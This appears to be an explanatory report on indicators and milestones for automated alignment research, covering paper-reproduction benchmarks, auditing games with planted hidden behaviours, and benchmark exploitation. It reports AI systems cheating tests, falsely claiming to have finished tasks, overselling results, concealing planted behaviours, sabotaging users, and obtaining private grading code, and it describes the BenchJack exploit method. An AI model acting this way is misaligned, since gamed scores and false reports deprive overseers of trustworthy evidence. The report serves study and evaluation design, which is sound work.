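# Measurable milestones on the path to an automated alignment researcher

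## What an automated alignment researcher is and what a milestone must show

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. An automated alignment researcher would be an AI system that does this work with little or no human direction. Several AI developers want to build one, mainly because they expect AI systems to improve faster than human researchers can learn to make them safe. None has built one yet, but all of them use AI heavily in their research. The figures they publish about that use are hard to interpret without a few definitions.

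### What alignment researchers do

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that most current work concentrates on behaviour. This focus is unsurprising because, of the three, only behaviour can be observed directly.

Much alignment research consists of experiments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of Betley and colleagues, who took finished language models, trained them further on code with security holes, and found that the models became notably misaligned, even in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers build tools such as Petri, which Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes as an automated auditing tool. Petri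 runs a model through long test conversations and measures how often it deceives, flatters the user or gives in to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past its safety training). Some alignment research is just argument. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that a trained model might come to pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for, and that the difference might not show until circumstances changed. Nobody could test this at the time, so readers had to judge it by the reasoning alone.

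The candidates for automating this work are AI agents. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent as defined in the *Singapore Consensus* makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents.

Developers usually test agents and models on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Public benchmarks cover deception and jailbreaks, among many other topics. A score means little without a baseline, such as the score of the same model before anyone changed it, or the score of people who attempted the same task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to reduce various kinds of bad behaviour in a model, and gave 28 experienced researchers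 up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks for comparison. They also used a held-out test, which contained material that the agents never saw or optimised against. A model should do well on a held-out test if the agent fixed the underlying behaviour, but badly if the agent only trained it to pass one particular set of questions.

### The goal from 2022 to 2025

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that researchers stop trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves and aim for a "minimal viable product," an AI system aligned well enough and useful enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable successors. The system did not need to be smarter than the best human experts. He argued that the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, that machines can try many things in parallel, and that judging an alignment idea is often easier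 than coming up with one.

Later writers kept the idea but changed the standard. Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, a much higher standard than speeding up the work. Under this definition, humans could still review the research as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. Carlsmith reserves "hand-off" for the later stage when humans no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the work.

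OpenAI adopted the goal officially on 5 July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans. The plan had three parts:

- Develop a training method that scales, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge.
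- Validate the resulting model by searching automatically for problematic behaviour and for problematic internal workings.
- Stress-test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods catch them.

The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It did not say how to recognise a roughly human-level alignment researcher, but it did say in a footnote that a solution to the larger problem had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

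OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Both leaders had already left, and the company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen sources who said the team had never received anything close to the promised share. One of them said the company had never settled how to calculate it. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Although the commitment specified a percentage, nobody could have said for most of its duration whether OpenAI was keeping it.

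In October 2025 OpenAI set new target dates. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, said the company planned a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run research projects independently, by March 2028. The target no longer included the word "alignment", and OpenAI had yet to define an automated AI researcher. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as wanting to build a true automated AI researcher and "define what that means", rather than find a definition of artificial general intelligence that would satisfy everyone.

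### Indicators, milestones and proxies

Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in the January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* that he expected the automated alignment researcher to be "a bunch of incremental improvements to the existing models". If so, there will be no clear moment when it arrives, and someone will have to define milestones along the way.

An indicator is a quantity that can be measured repeatedly to show progress, such as the share of assigned tasks that agents finish. A milestone is a level of an indicator, fixed in advance, that counts as a step reached. Fixing the level in advance matters because a developer that picks it after seeing the results can always pick one it has already reached. "Research intern by September 2026" has a date but no indicator, so on its own it is closer to an ambition than a milestone.

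A proxy is something people measure in place of what they want to know. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment research depends on proxies more than most fields do. Researchers want to know whether an advanced AI system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it the chance and watch. So they run honesty tests, look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, or try their methods on weaker and safer models, and then judge how far the results carry over.

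An indicator of automated alignment research therefore tends to involve two proxies. The agent's score is a proxy for the quality of its research, and the benchmark behind the score is a proxy for the alignment of the model the agent was working on. Either can fail without the other. For example, an agent might raise a model's score on an honesty benchmark without cheating, while the model remains just as dishonest in situations the benchmark does not cover.

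### Research that a score can settle

Some research is outcome-gradable, meaning that a score can show whether it succeeded without an expert judging the work. For example, if the task is to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its other abilities, researchers can run benchmarks before and after the change. Other research has no such score, and only people who know the field can judge its quality.

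Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree about the answers. On fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because an agent trained on that judgement will learn its mistakes, and a reviewer who shares them will not notice. They don't consider fuzziness alone a problem, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so.

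Experiments are not always outcome-gradable. The insecure-code experiment produced numbers, but an expert has to judge whether it was worth running and what it implies about models that nobody trained on bad code. Carlsmith puts work of this kind in a middle category, "normal science", between research that aims to push up a single number and conceptual research. Neither experiment nor formal proof can check conceptual research at the time when someone has to evaluate it, and this is where Carlsmith worries most that failures of evaluation will hold up automation. Topics can also change category as models improve. Researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical.

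Designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical work, according to Cotton-Barratt (2026) in *Three types of automated alignment work*, which classes it with conceptual research even though the same people often do both in practice. So when agents do well on an outcome-gradable task, people have usually already done a difficult part of the research by deciding what to measure.

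### Can the score rise without better research?

This commonly happens in two ways. The first is reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score by a route that does not serve the score's purpose, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two since-superseded models from the first half of 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed such a task in 29% of samples. These tasks were chosen to bring the behaviour out, and the rates on ordinary work should be much lower. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes milder forms in everyday use. Models oversell their results, leave out problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more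 difficult tasks. This is a problem for measuring progress towards an automated researcher, because those tasks matter most.

The developer can also influence whether a milestone is met, without cheating, by choosing what counts as a research task, which tasks enter the average, and when to stop collecting data. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its research-intern goal, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes clear that the company used its own definition and measurements. The claim may still be true, but an outsider who wants to check it needs the task list and the grading rules as well as the result.

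### Would it rise just as much if only general capability improved?

Models get better at nearly everything with each generation, so almost any score that involves writing code or running experiments will go up. Leike noted in 2022 that most of the hours in empirical alignment research are spent on the same activities as in other machine learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. Cotton-Barratt finds that the abilities needed to automate empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those needed to automate capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful.

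An alignment researcher has to be able to code, so an indicator of progress toward automating one should partly reflect general capability. OpenAI takes roughly this view when it writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an automated alignment researcher. But the case for automating alignment research is that safety work has to keep pace with capabilities work, and an indicator that rises equally with both cannot show whether it is doing so. Safety work may fall behind because capabilities researchers can usually measure the property they want, change the training and measure again, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, while alignment researchers have to stop and ask what their proxies mean.

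### An invented example

Suppose a company announces the milestone "agents complete 50% of research tasks". To check whether it has reached it, the company lists 200 tasks that its alignment team did last quarter. Of these, 120 were coding jobs that took a person two hours each, 50 were analyses of results that took eight hours each, and 30 were decisions about what to study next or what a finding meant, which took forty hours each. The agents complete 90 of the coding jobs, 10 of the analyses and none of the decisions, for a total of 100 tasks, which meets the milestone.

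The same quarter's work supports several other figures.

| What the company counts | Agents' share |
|---|---|
| All tasks, equally weighted | 100 of 200, or 50% |
| Only the coding jobs, which have automatic tests | 90 of 120, or 75% |
| All tasks, weighted by human working time | 260 of 1,840 hours, or 14% |
| All tasks, after experts check the passes and reject 20 | 80 of 200, or 40% |
| The same, without the 44 that needed a human intervention | 36 of 200, or 18% |

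Each of these figures is honest. The choice of tasks alone moves the result from 50% to 75%, and weighting all the tasks by working time lowers it to 14%. The highest figure leaves out work that has no automatic test, which a company might reasonably do because that work is hard to grade.

The choice of grader matters because an automatic test will pass some faulty work, and an AI grader may put too much trust in an agent's confident summary of its work. Experts would catch more errors, but they are slow and sometimes disagree.

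Permitted help is the easiest of these to overlook. Help given before the task starts is harder to count than interventions, where a person corrects or redirects the agent during the task. Someone who writes three pages of instructions explaining which experiment to run and which pitfalls to avoid has done part of the research, and this will raise the agent's success rate. Retries help too, but an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts has completed the task only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

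Now suppose a better coding model comes out, and the agents finish 115 of the coding jobs instead of 90. The headline figure rises from 50% to 62.5%, though the agents are no better at analysing results or deciding what to study. To check whether the rise is specific to alignment, the company could give the same agents 200 tasks from a team that works on making models more powerful. If the agents' completion rate rose by as much there, general capability could explain the result. If they now completed 80% of that team's tasks, the company would have passed its alignment milestone while agents were contributing more to making models powerful than to keeping them safe.

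## Tests with known answers: reproducing papers and finding planted flaws

An agent's work is easiest to check when somebody already knows the answer. The agent may have to reproduce a result from a published paper, or find a flaw that researchers planted in a model. The tester settles the tasks and the marking scheme before the agent starts, which removes some of the discretion that let the invented company's figure range from 14% to 75%. But these tests can only cover research that somebody has already done.

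### How PaperBench scores an attempt

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. All 20 had been selected for talks or as highlights at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives the paper, a list of clarifications from its authors, and a computer with one graphics processor. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' own code. It must write all the code needed to repeat the experiments, plus one script that runs everything.

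When the agent stops, the testers copy its code to a fresh machine and run the script there. This separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file. A language model then grades the outcome against a rubric the agent has never seen.

Each rubric is a tree. The root is a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. Each level below splits this into narrower requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, or leaves, in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

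Every leaf has one of three types:

- Code Development: the agent's code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- Execution: that part actually ran.
- Result Match: the run produced the result that the paper reports.

The judge gives each leaf a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Each higher requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the root is the agent's score for the paper. The weights reflect how important a requirement is to the paper, not how hard it is to meet.

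Suppose a paper claims that a training method makes a model less toxic while leaving its writing just as fluent. The rubric has one branch for each claim, and the toxicity branch has three times the weight of the fluency branch.

| Branch | Requirement | Type | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (weight 3) | Code for the training method | Code Development | 1 | Pass |
| Toxicity (weight 3) | Training ran on the stated data | Execution | 1 | Pass |
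| Toxicity (weight 3) | Toxicity falls as the paper reports | Result Match | 2 | Fail |
| Fluency (weight 1) | Code for the fluency test | Code Development | 1 | Pass |
| Fluency (weight 1) | Test ran on both models | Execution | 1 | Fail |
| Fluency (weight 1) | Both models score about the same | Result Match | 2 | Fail |

The toxicity branch scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%. The fluency branch scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 25%. The whole attempt scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 4, or about 44%, although the agent has not reproduced any results.

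Starace and colleagues gave partial credit in PaperBench so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Gradual change is useful in an indicator, but partial credit makes milestones easy to misread. An agent can average 50% on PaperBench without fully reproducing any of the papers.

The score also depends on which leaves are graded. In a cheaper version of the test, the judge reads the code and nobody runs it. Using the same agent program, OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated (0.48). o1 evidently found it much easier to write code that looked right than to get the experiment to work.

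The judge makes mistakes too. Its F1 score against human graders was 0.83. F1 combines the share of true passes a grader finds with the share of its passes that are correct, and a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Starace and colleagues accepted this because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, while the judge cost about $66.

### Reproduction scores since 2025

In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average score of 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When the testers removed the option of stopping, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%.

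Eight people with a PhD in machine learning, or studying for one, also attempted a few of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model led in the early hours but then mostly stopped improving, and the people overtook it after about a day. They were allowed to use AI assistants, so the results don't show how o1 compares with unaided humans.

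*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports more recent average scores on all 20 papers, 30.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 33.7% with GLM-5. With PaperBench's original scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), the same models reached at most 20.6% and 22.6%, so the better scaffold added about ten points.

Neither model was the strongest available, so 33.7% probably understates what agents can do now. In late 2025, OpenAI used ten of the papers to test models for its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got OpenAI's highest score up to then, and GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point lower. OpenAI has since moved to other tests, and its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include PaperBench.

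Newer benchmarks with stricter marking give lower figures. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, took 100 papers from a 2025 conference and fixed one number in each that the agent had to reproduce within a tolerance. They sorted the papers by what the authors had released:

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
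| No code | 15% |

The agents failed on most papers even when everything they needed was available. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing power was not the main reason. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, none of them from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these rates don't show how frontier models perform. For comparison, they cite an earlier project in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

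GPT-6 Astra was tested on a similar benchmark, PaperBenchX, according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. It did best of ten configurations, fully reproducing 13 of 93 papers from across the sciences (13.98%). Despite the name, PaperBenchX is a different benchmark from PaperBench. The 13.98% counts only complete reproductions, while the 33.7% includes partial credit, so the lower figure doesn't show that agents got worse.

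Developers can also train agents directly to reproduce papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) built a large set of replication tasks with automatically written rubrics and trained an agent on the scores. The agent has 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and uses other coding agents as tools. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on held-out replication tasks. The skill may well be useful, and Hughes reports that the agent works in a more scientifically principled way. But once developers train on reproduction, a rising score is weaker evidence that an agent can do other kinds of research, because it may have improved mainly at reproduction.

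### Rerunning a paper's own code

*CORE-Bench* (2024), by Siegel and colleagues, sets an easier task. The agent receives the code and data behind a paper and must get the code to run and answer questions about the output. The benchmark has 270 tasks at three levels of difficulty, based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent has only the code, the data and the README, and must work out which software to install and what to run.

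In 2024 the best agent answered 60% of tasks correctly at the easiest level. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed scores at the hardest level, including 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5. By June 2026 the test was essentially solved. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that the top agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100% on a corrected set of 39 tasks.

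Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the original tasks, including wrong answer keys and unsolvable problems. In 20 tasks they found shortcuts, such as an answer in one of the files supplied to the agent. Few of these faults had mattered earlier, because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. A benchmark may therefore be least trustworthy when scores approach the maximum, which is also when a developer is most likely to announce a milestone.

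The scaffold mattered even more here than on PaperBench. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another, on the same tasks and at the same reasoning setting. A milestone that specifies only a model and a score omits a factor that can change the score by more than 40 points.

Agents can solve all of CORE-Bench but only 41% of the easiest papers in *RECLAIM*. Some of the difference must come from the models, since Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest ones. The papers also differ. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues used only papers whose code somebody had already confirmed to work. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the authors had released the materials, but the agent had to find out whether they ran, which is closer to what a researcher faces when opening a stranger's code.

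### Reproducing safety papers

None of these benchmarks focuses on alignment. A limited search found no test in which agents reproduced a set of alignment or safety papers, and no 2026 system card that reported one.

PaperBench includes one paper on alignment, a study of how a common method for training models on human preferences affects toxic output. The paper accounts for one twentieth of the average score, so failing it completely would lower an agent's score by at most five percentage points.

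The closest equivalent in a system card is a debugging test that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra. The model had to find and fix 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Six of the tasks involved alignment auditing. In these, the model was not told what to look for and had to rediscover misaligned behaviour, or a badly designed training environment, that OpenAI had found in a real experiment.

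Astra scored 78.05% overall, or 32 of the 41 tasks. OpenAI judged this a meaningful improvement on the previous model but below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The overall score doesn't show how many of the six alignment tasks Astra solved, because it could have solved 32 of the other 35 and failed all six. Six tasks are also too few to track progress, since solving one more would raise the alignment score by 17 percentage points.

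A proper test seems feasible, because many alignment papers report experiments on small open models. The insecure-code experiment, for example, mainly requires further training and a set of test questions. A tester could specify one result to reproduce from each paper, as Salunkhe and colleagues did, and include an equal number of papers on making models more capable, matched for difficulty. If agents reproduced both groups equally well, the alignment papers would add little as a separate indicator. It would be worth knowing if agents did worse on the alignment papers, but nobody seems to know yet whether they do.

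### What reproduction leaves out

The testers choose the question for the agent. In *RECLAIM*, for example, they picked the paper's central claim, found the cheapest experiment that would establish it, and told the agent which number to aim for.

The agent also doesn't usually need to check whether the paper is right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench favours projects already known to be reproducible, so an agent that assumes every paper is correct is at no disadvantage. The same paper describes an alternative, REPRO-Bench, which deliberately includes social science papers with weak results. Agents must rate from 1 to 4 how well each paper's major findings hold up, and their performance is still low.

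Agents have become much better at finding errors by reading. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors AI systems catch in papers that evaluate government policies. Early in 2025, the first reasoning models caught about 30%. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July one model caught 99% of the errors in papers with a single error. These figures measure recall, the share of real errors that the system reports. A system that objected to every sentence would have perfect recall, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assess false alarms separately, though with an older model than the one that reached 99%. The errors in their test also come from a fixed list of types. Alignment papers can contain ordinary mistakes like these, but they can also go wrong because a measurement does not mean what the researchers think it means, which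 is harder to put on a list.

The evidence is less encouraging on whether agents can tell when their own work is wrong. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each CORE-Bench task. The agents had succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%. Underconfidence alone would be easy to correct for, but none of the agents seemed to do better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If an automated researcher worked this way, a human would have to check all of its results to find the few bad ones.

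Finally, the model may have learned the answer in training. For almost all the PaperBench papers, the authors' code is on the web. Starace and colleagues thought that models of early 2025 were mostly too old to have learned from it, but warned that later models could, which would inflate their scores. Today's models are newer than the papers by two years or more, so some of the rise in scores since 2025 may be due to recall. Blocking the authors' websites during the test does not prevent this. Salunkhe and colleagues have a better remedy, which is to rebuild the benchmark each year from new papers, although results from different years will then cover different tasks.

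### A harder version of the test

Testers could avoid the memory problem by using unpublished results. They would give the agent the question and set-up of a finished experiment, ask it to run the experiment, and compare the agent's findings with the original result. OpenAI's debugging test works roughly like this, since its bugs come from internal projects. But outsiders cannot inspect the tasks unless the company publishes them, and publishing them could bring back the memory problem.

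To test whether agents notice false results, a tester could take 40 papers whose results are known to be sound and change the main number in 20 of them, for example by reporting a two-point improvement in accuracy as ten points. An agent that reports success on all 40 would score perfectly on an ordinary reproduction benchmark, but here it would have confirmed 20 false results. If an agent rejects all 40, it catches every alteration but also raises 20 false alarms. A useful agent confirms most of the sound papers and disputes most of the altered ones, so the tester has to report both rates.

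The altered-paper test only works with agents that already reproduce sound papers reliably. If an agent that normally fails on 60% of papers doesn't get the published number, the cause is most likely a bug in its own code, and the agent would be right not to blame the paper. The test could therefore serve as a later milestone, after agents succeed on unaltered papers.

Two benchmarks go beyond repeating what a paper did. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) asks an agent to replicate 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences without giving it the new data it needs. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses 48 computer science papers with working code. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the testers delete the code for each paper's main contribution and give an agent five hours, without internet access, to write something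 better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 of the 48 papers, and GPT-6 Astra beat it on 22.

This is an impressive result, and memory explains less of it than it would of a reproduction score, because an agent that recalled the authors' code would only match their result. It also suggests that low reproduction scores do not show a general weakness at research engineering. Agents seem to do better when the surrounding code already runs and the goal is to beat a number than when they have to build everything and match a specific number. The first situation is more favourable for outcome-gradable alignment research, provided that people have already set up the code and the metric.

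### Planting flaws in models

Reproducing papers is a general research skill. Alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, is much closer to the work an automated alignment researcher would do. When an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether there was nothing to find or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore train a copy of a model to have some hidden behaviour, give the copy to an auditor who does not know what the behaviour is, and compare the auditor's report with what they planted.

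Evan Hubinger proposed an "auditing game" along these lines several years ago in *Automating Auditing*, written as a research plan for Redwood Research when it was new. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version with human auditors. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of its researchers, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model.

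In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human auditors with agents. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives slow human audits as one reason, and the difficulty of validating them as another. One agent investigates a model freely. It can chat with the model, analyse data, and use interpretability tools, which look for meaning in a model's internal activity. This agent succeeded in only 13% of its attempts at the auditing game. Another agent holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. (Anthropic built a third agent to write new evaluations, which is a different kind of task.)

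The agents that scored 13% and 70% had different assignments and different target models, so the gap does not show that talking to a model works better than investigating it. An agent's score can also depend on what the testers planted, because a behaviour that comes up readily in conversation is easier to find than an objective that the model has learned to conceal. The conversational agent also found something that nobody had planted, a tendency of Claude 4 models to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state, which is some evidence that the skill carries over to real models.

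*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test larger and more standard by releasing 56 models with planted behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation, or being secretly loyal to someone. The models were trained not to admit these behaviours when an auditor asks. For part of this training, a language model rewrote answers that came too close to an admission, steering them to a safer topic so that they read like an ordinary assistant's.

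Sheshadri and colleagues also built an auditing agent and varied its tools to see which ones helped. Tools that worked well in standalone tests often failed to make the agent more successful. The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only the target model's inputs and outputs and don't examine its internals. Success also varied a great deal with the training method used to plant the behaviour, so a single success rate for auditing agents would mean little without a description of how the testers had trained the target models.

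Swapping tools also helps to separate progress in auditing from general capability. If a new tool raises the score while the model stays the same, that is progress in auditing, whereas a gain from having a stronger model run the audit may come entirely from general capability. Few other indicators of alignment research allow such a clean comparison.

A high score on planted flaws may not mean that an auditor would do as well on a dangerous model. Planted flaws come from short, deliberate training, and a flaw that arose during ordinary training might leave different traces inside the model or appear in different situations. Testers can also plant only the flaws they have thought of. In a further experiment, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The models generally did this only when Anthropic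 staff were using them, so an auditor could not rely on ordinary test conversations. But Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade an audit. The most important case is a model that tries to avoid detection, which would be harder to audit.

### Should auditing have a score?

Sam Marks, who worked on *AuditBench*, had argued for this approach the year before in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025). Marks complained that alignment researchers often do not know what they are doing or how to tell whether it is working. People who design model architectures, by contrast, can check whether a new design lowers the model's prediction error for the same amount of computing. Marks proposed giving auditing researchers the equally clear job of building tools that improve the performance of auditing agents on a standard set of test models.

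Richard Ngo disagreed strongly in a reply on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Ngo called numbers-go-up science an oxymoron, arguing that great science comes from new ways of describing a subject, and that no existing score can compare these with the old ones. Ngo thinks alignment is a serious problem because machine learning researchers pursue higher scores instead of deep explanations of how artificial minds work. Ngo therefore argued that making alignment research more like the rest of machine learning would steer people away from what alignment research ought to contribute.

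Better test models would answer the complaint that a particular benchmark is bad, but they would not satisfy Ngo, who thinks that even a good score directs effort to the wrong place. His objection seems too broad, because researchers can invent a new way of describing what goes on inside a model and then use an auditing test to see whether it helps anyone find hidden behaviour. An insight that never helped on such a test would not be worthless, but it would need other evidence in its favour.

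Ngo's argument about what happens to a field once it has a score is stronger. Researchers who need publishable results will tend to work on the flaws in the standard set, and agents will have even less reason to look elsewhere, since a score is often their only guide. A rising auditing score can show that agents are getting better at finding kinds of flaw that people already understand, but it is no evidence that they can work out which flaws to worry about. Working that out is part of the conceptual research that Carlsmith expects to be hardest to evaluate.

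### Gaming the tests

All these scores rest on the assumption that the agent did the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how safe that assumption is. They built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for ways to cheat on a benchmark. It first maps how the benchmark runs and scores an agent. It then checks the design for eight common classes of flaw, such as leaving the answers where the agent can reach them or letting the agent change files that the grader relies on. Finally, it writes and tests an exploit, which may use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

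Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. It produced a working exploit for every benchmark, and on nine of the ten it got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited test of software repair, nine lines of code marked every test as passed. MLE-bench, in which agents compete on machine learning problems, is the closest of the ten to AI research and was among the nine with near-perfect scores.

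Patching worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. After one round of patches, almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, it found new exploits, and the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds brought that share below 10% on four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them. The others had problems that no code patch could fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place.

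An exploit shows only that an agent could cheat, so a published score may still have been earned honestly. But there are documented cases of cheating. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench that got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the solutions from the project's history. They also cite the evaluator METR, which saw two models from 2025 reward hack in more than 30% of runs. Agents doing alignment research have cheated too, as the next section describes.

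PaperBench and CORE-Bench were not among the ten. PaperBench has some of the protections that Wang and colleagues recommend, since the agent cannot see the rubric and its code runs again on a clean machine. One weak point is its judge, a language model that reads whatever the agent has written. Starace and colleagues suggest testing such judges with submissions designed to fool them. In 10 of their own 646 runs, the agent broke the rules in a simpler way, by using a banned website, and the testers set its score to zero. This rate is low, but the models were from 2024 and early 2025 and were not very good at the task or, presumably, at cheating on it.

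Salunkhe and colleagues went further in *RECLAIM* by treating the agent's report as a set of unverified claims. Their judge traces each number back to the run that produced it and gives no marks for a number copied from the paper. Three human graders scored the same runs without seeing the judge's marks, and agreed with it about as well as PaperBench's graders agreed with PaperBench's judge. Checks like this make cheating harder, but they only work if the agent can't access the grading system.

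A test is held out only as long as agents cannot reach it. According to OpenAI, some of its agents obtained private grading code in July 2026. A developer that reports a milestone on a held-out test should therefore also publish evidence that its agents had no access to the answers or the grader.

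## An experiment in which agents worked on one open alignment problem

In most of the tests so far, somebody knew the answer before the agent started. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a problem that had no known solution, but any attempt at it could be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents and let them find their own methods. The agents did far better than two of the researchers had, and some cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

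### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers align current models largely by training them to give answers that people rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether such code was safe to run or did what the user wanted. Their ratings would contain mistakes, and training would reward the assistant for matching those mistakes.

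Directly testing how well people can supervise a model much smarter than they are would require such a model. Burns and colleagues, of OpenAI's since-disbanded superalignment team, therefore used a small, weak model in place of the human. In this setup, called weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model labels examples, some incorrectly, and a stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. The open problem is how to train the student to perform as well as if all the labels had been correct.

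The strong student model could do better than its only teacher because it has already learned a great deal from the text it first trained on, and may well be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The teacher's labels only need to show it which of its abilities to use. However, the student could learn to predict those labels too well, including the mistakes.

The small model is an imperfect substitute for a person, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A future model will probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than today's student models copy a small model's mistakes. Today's student models were also trained on plenty of text by people who can do the task well, but nobody has written text that demonstrates superhuman ability.

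### Performance gap recovered

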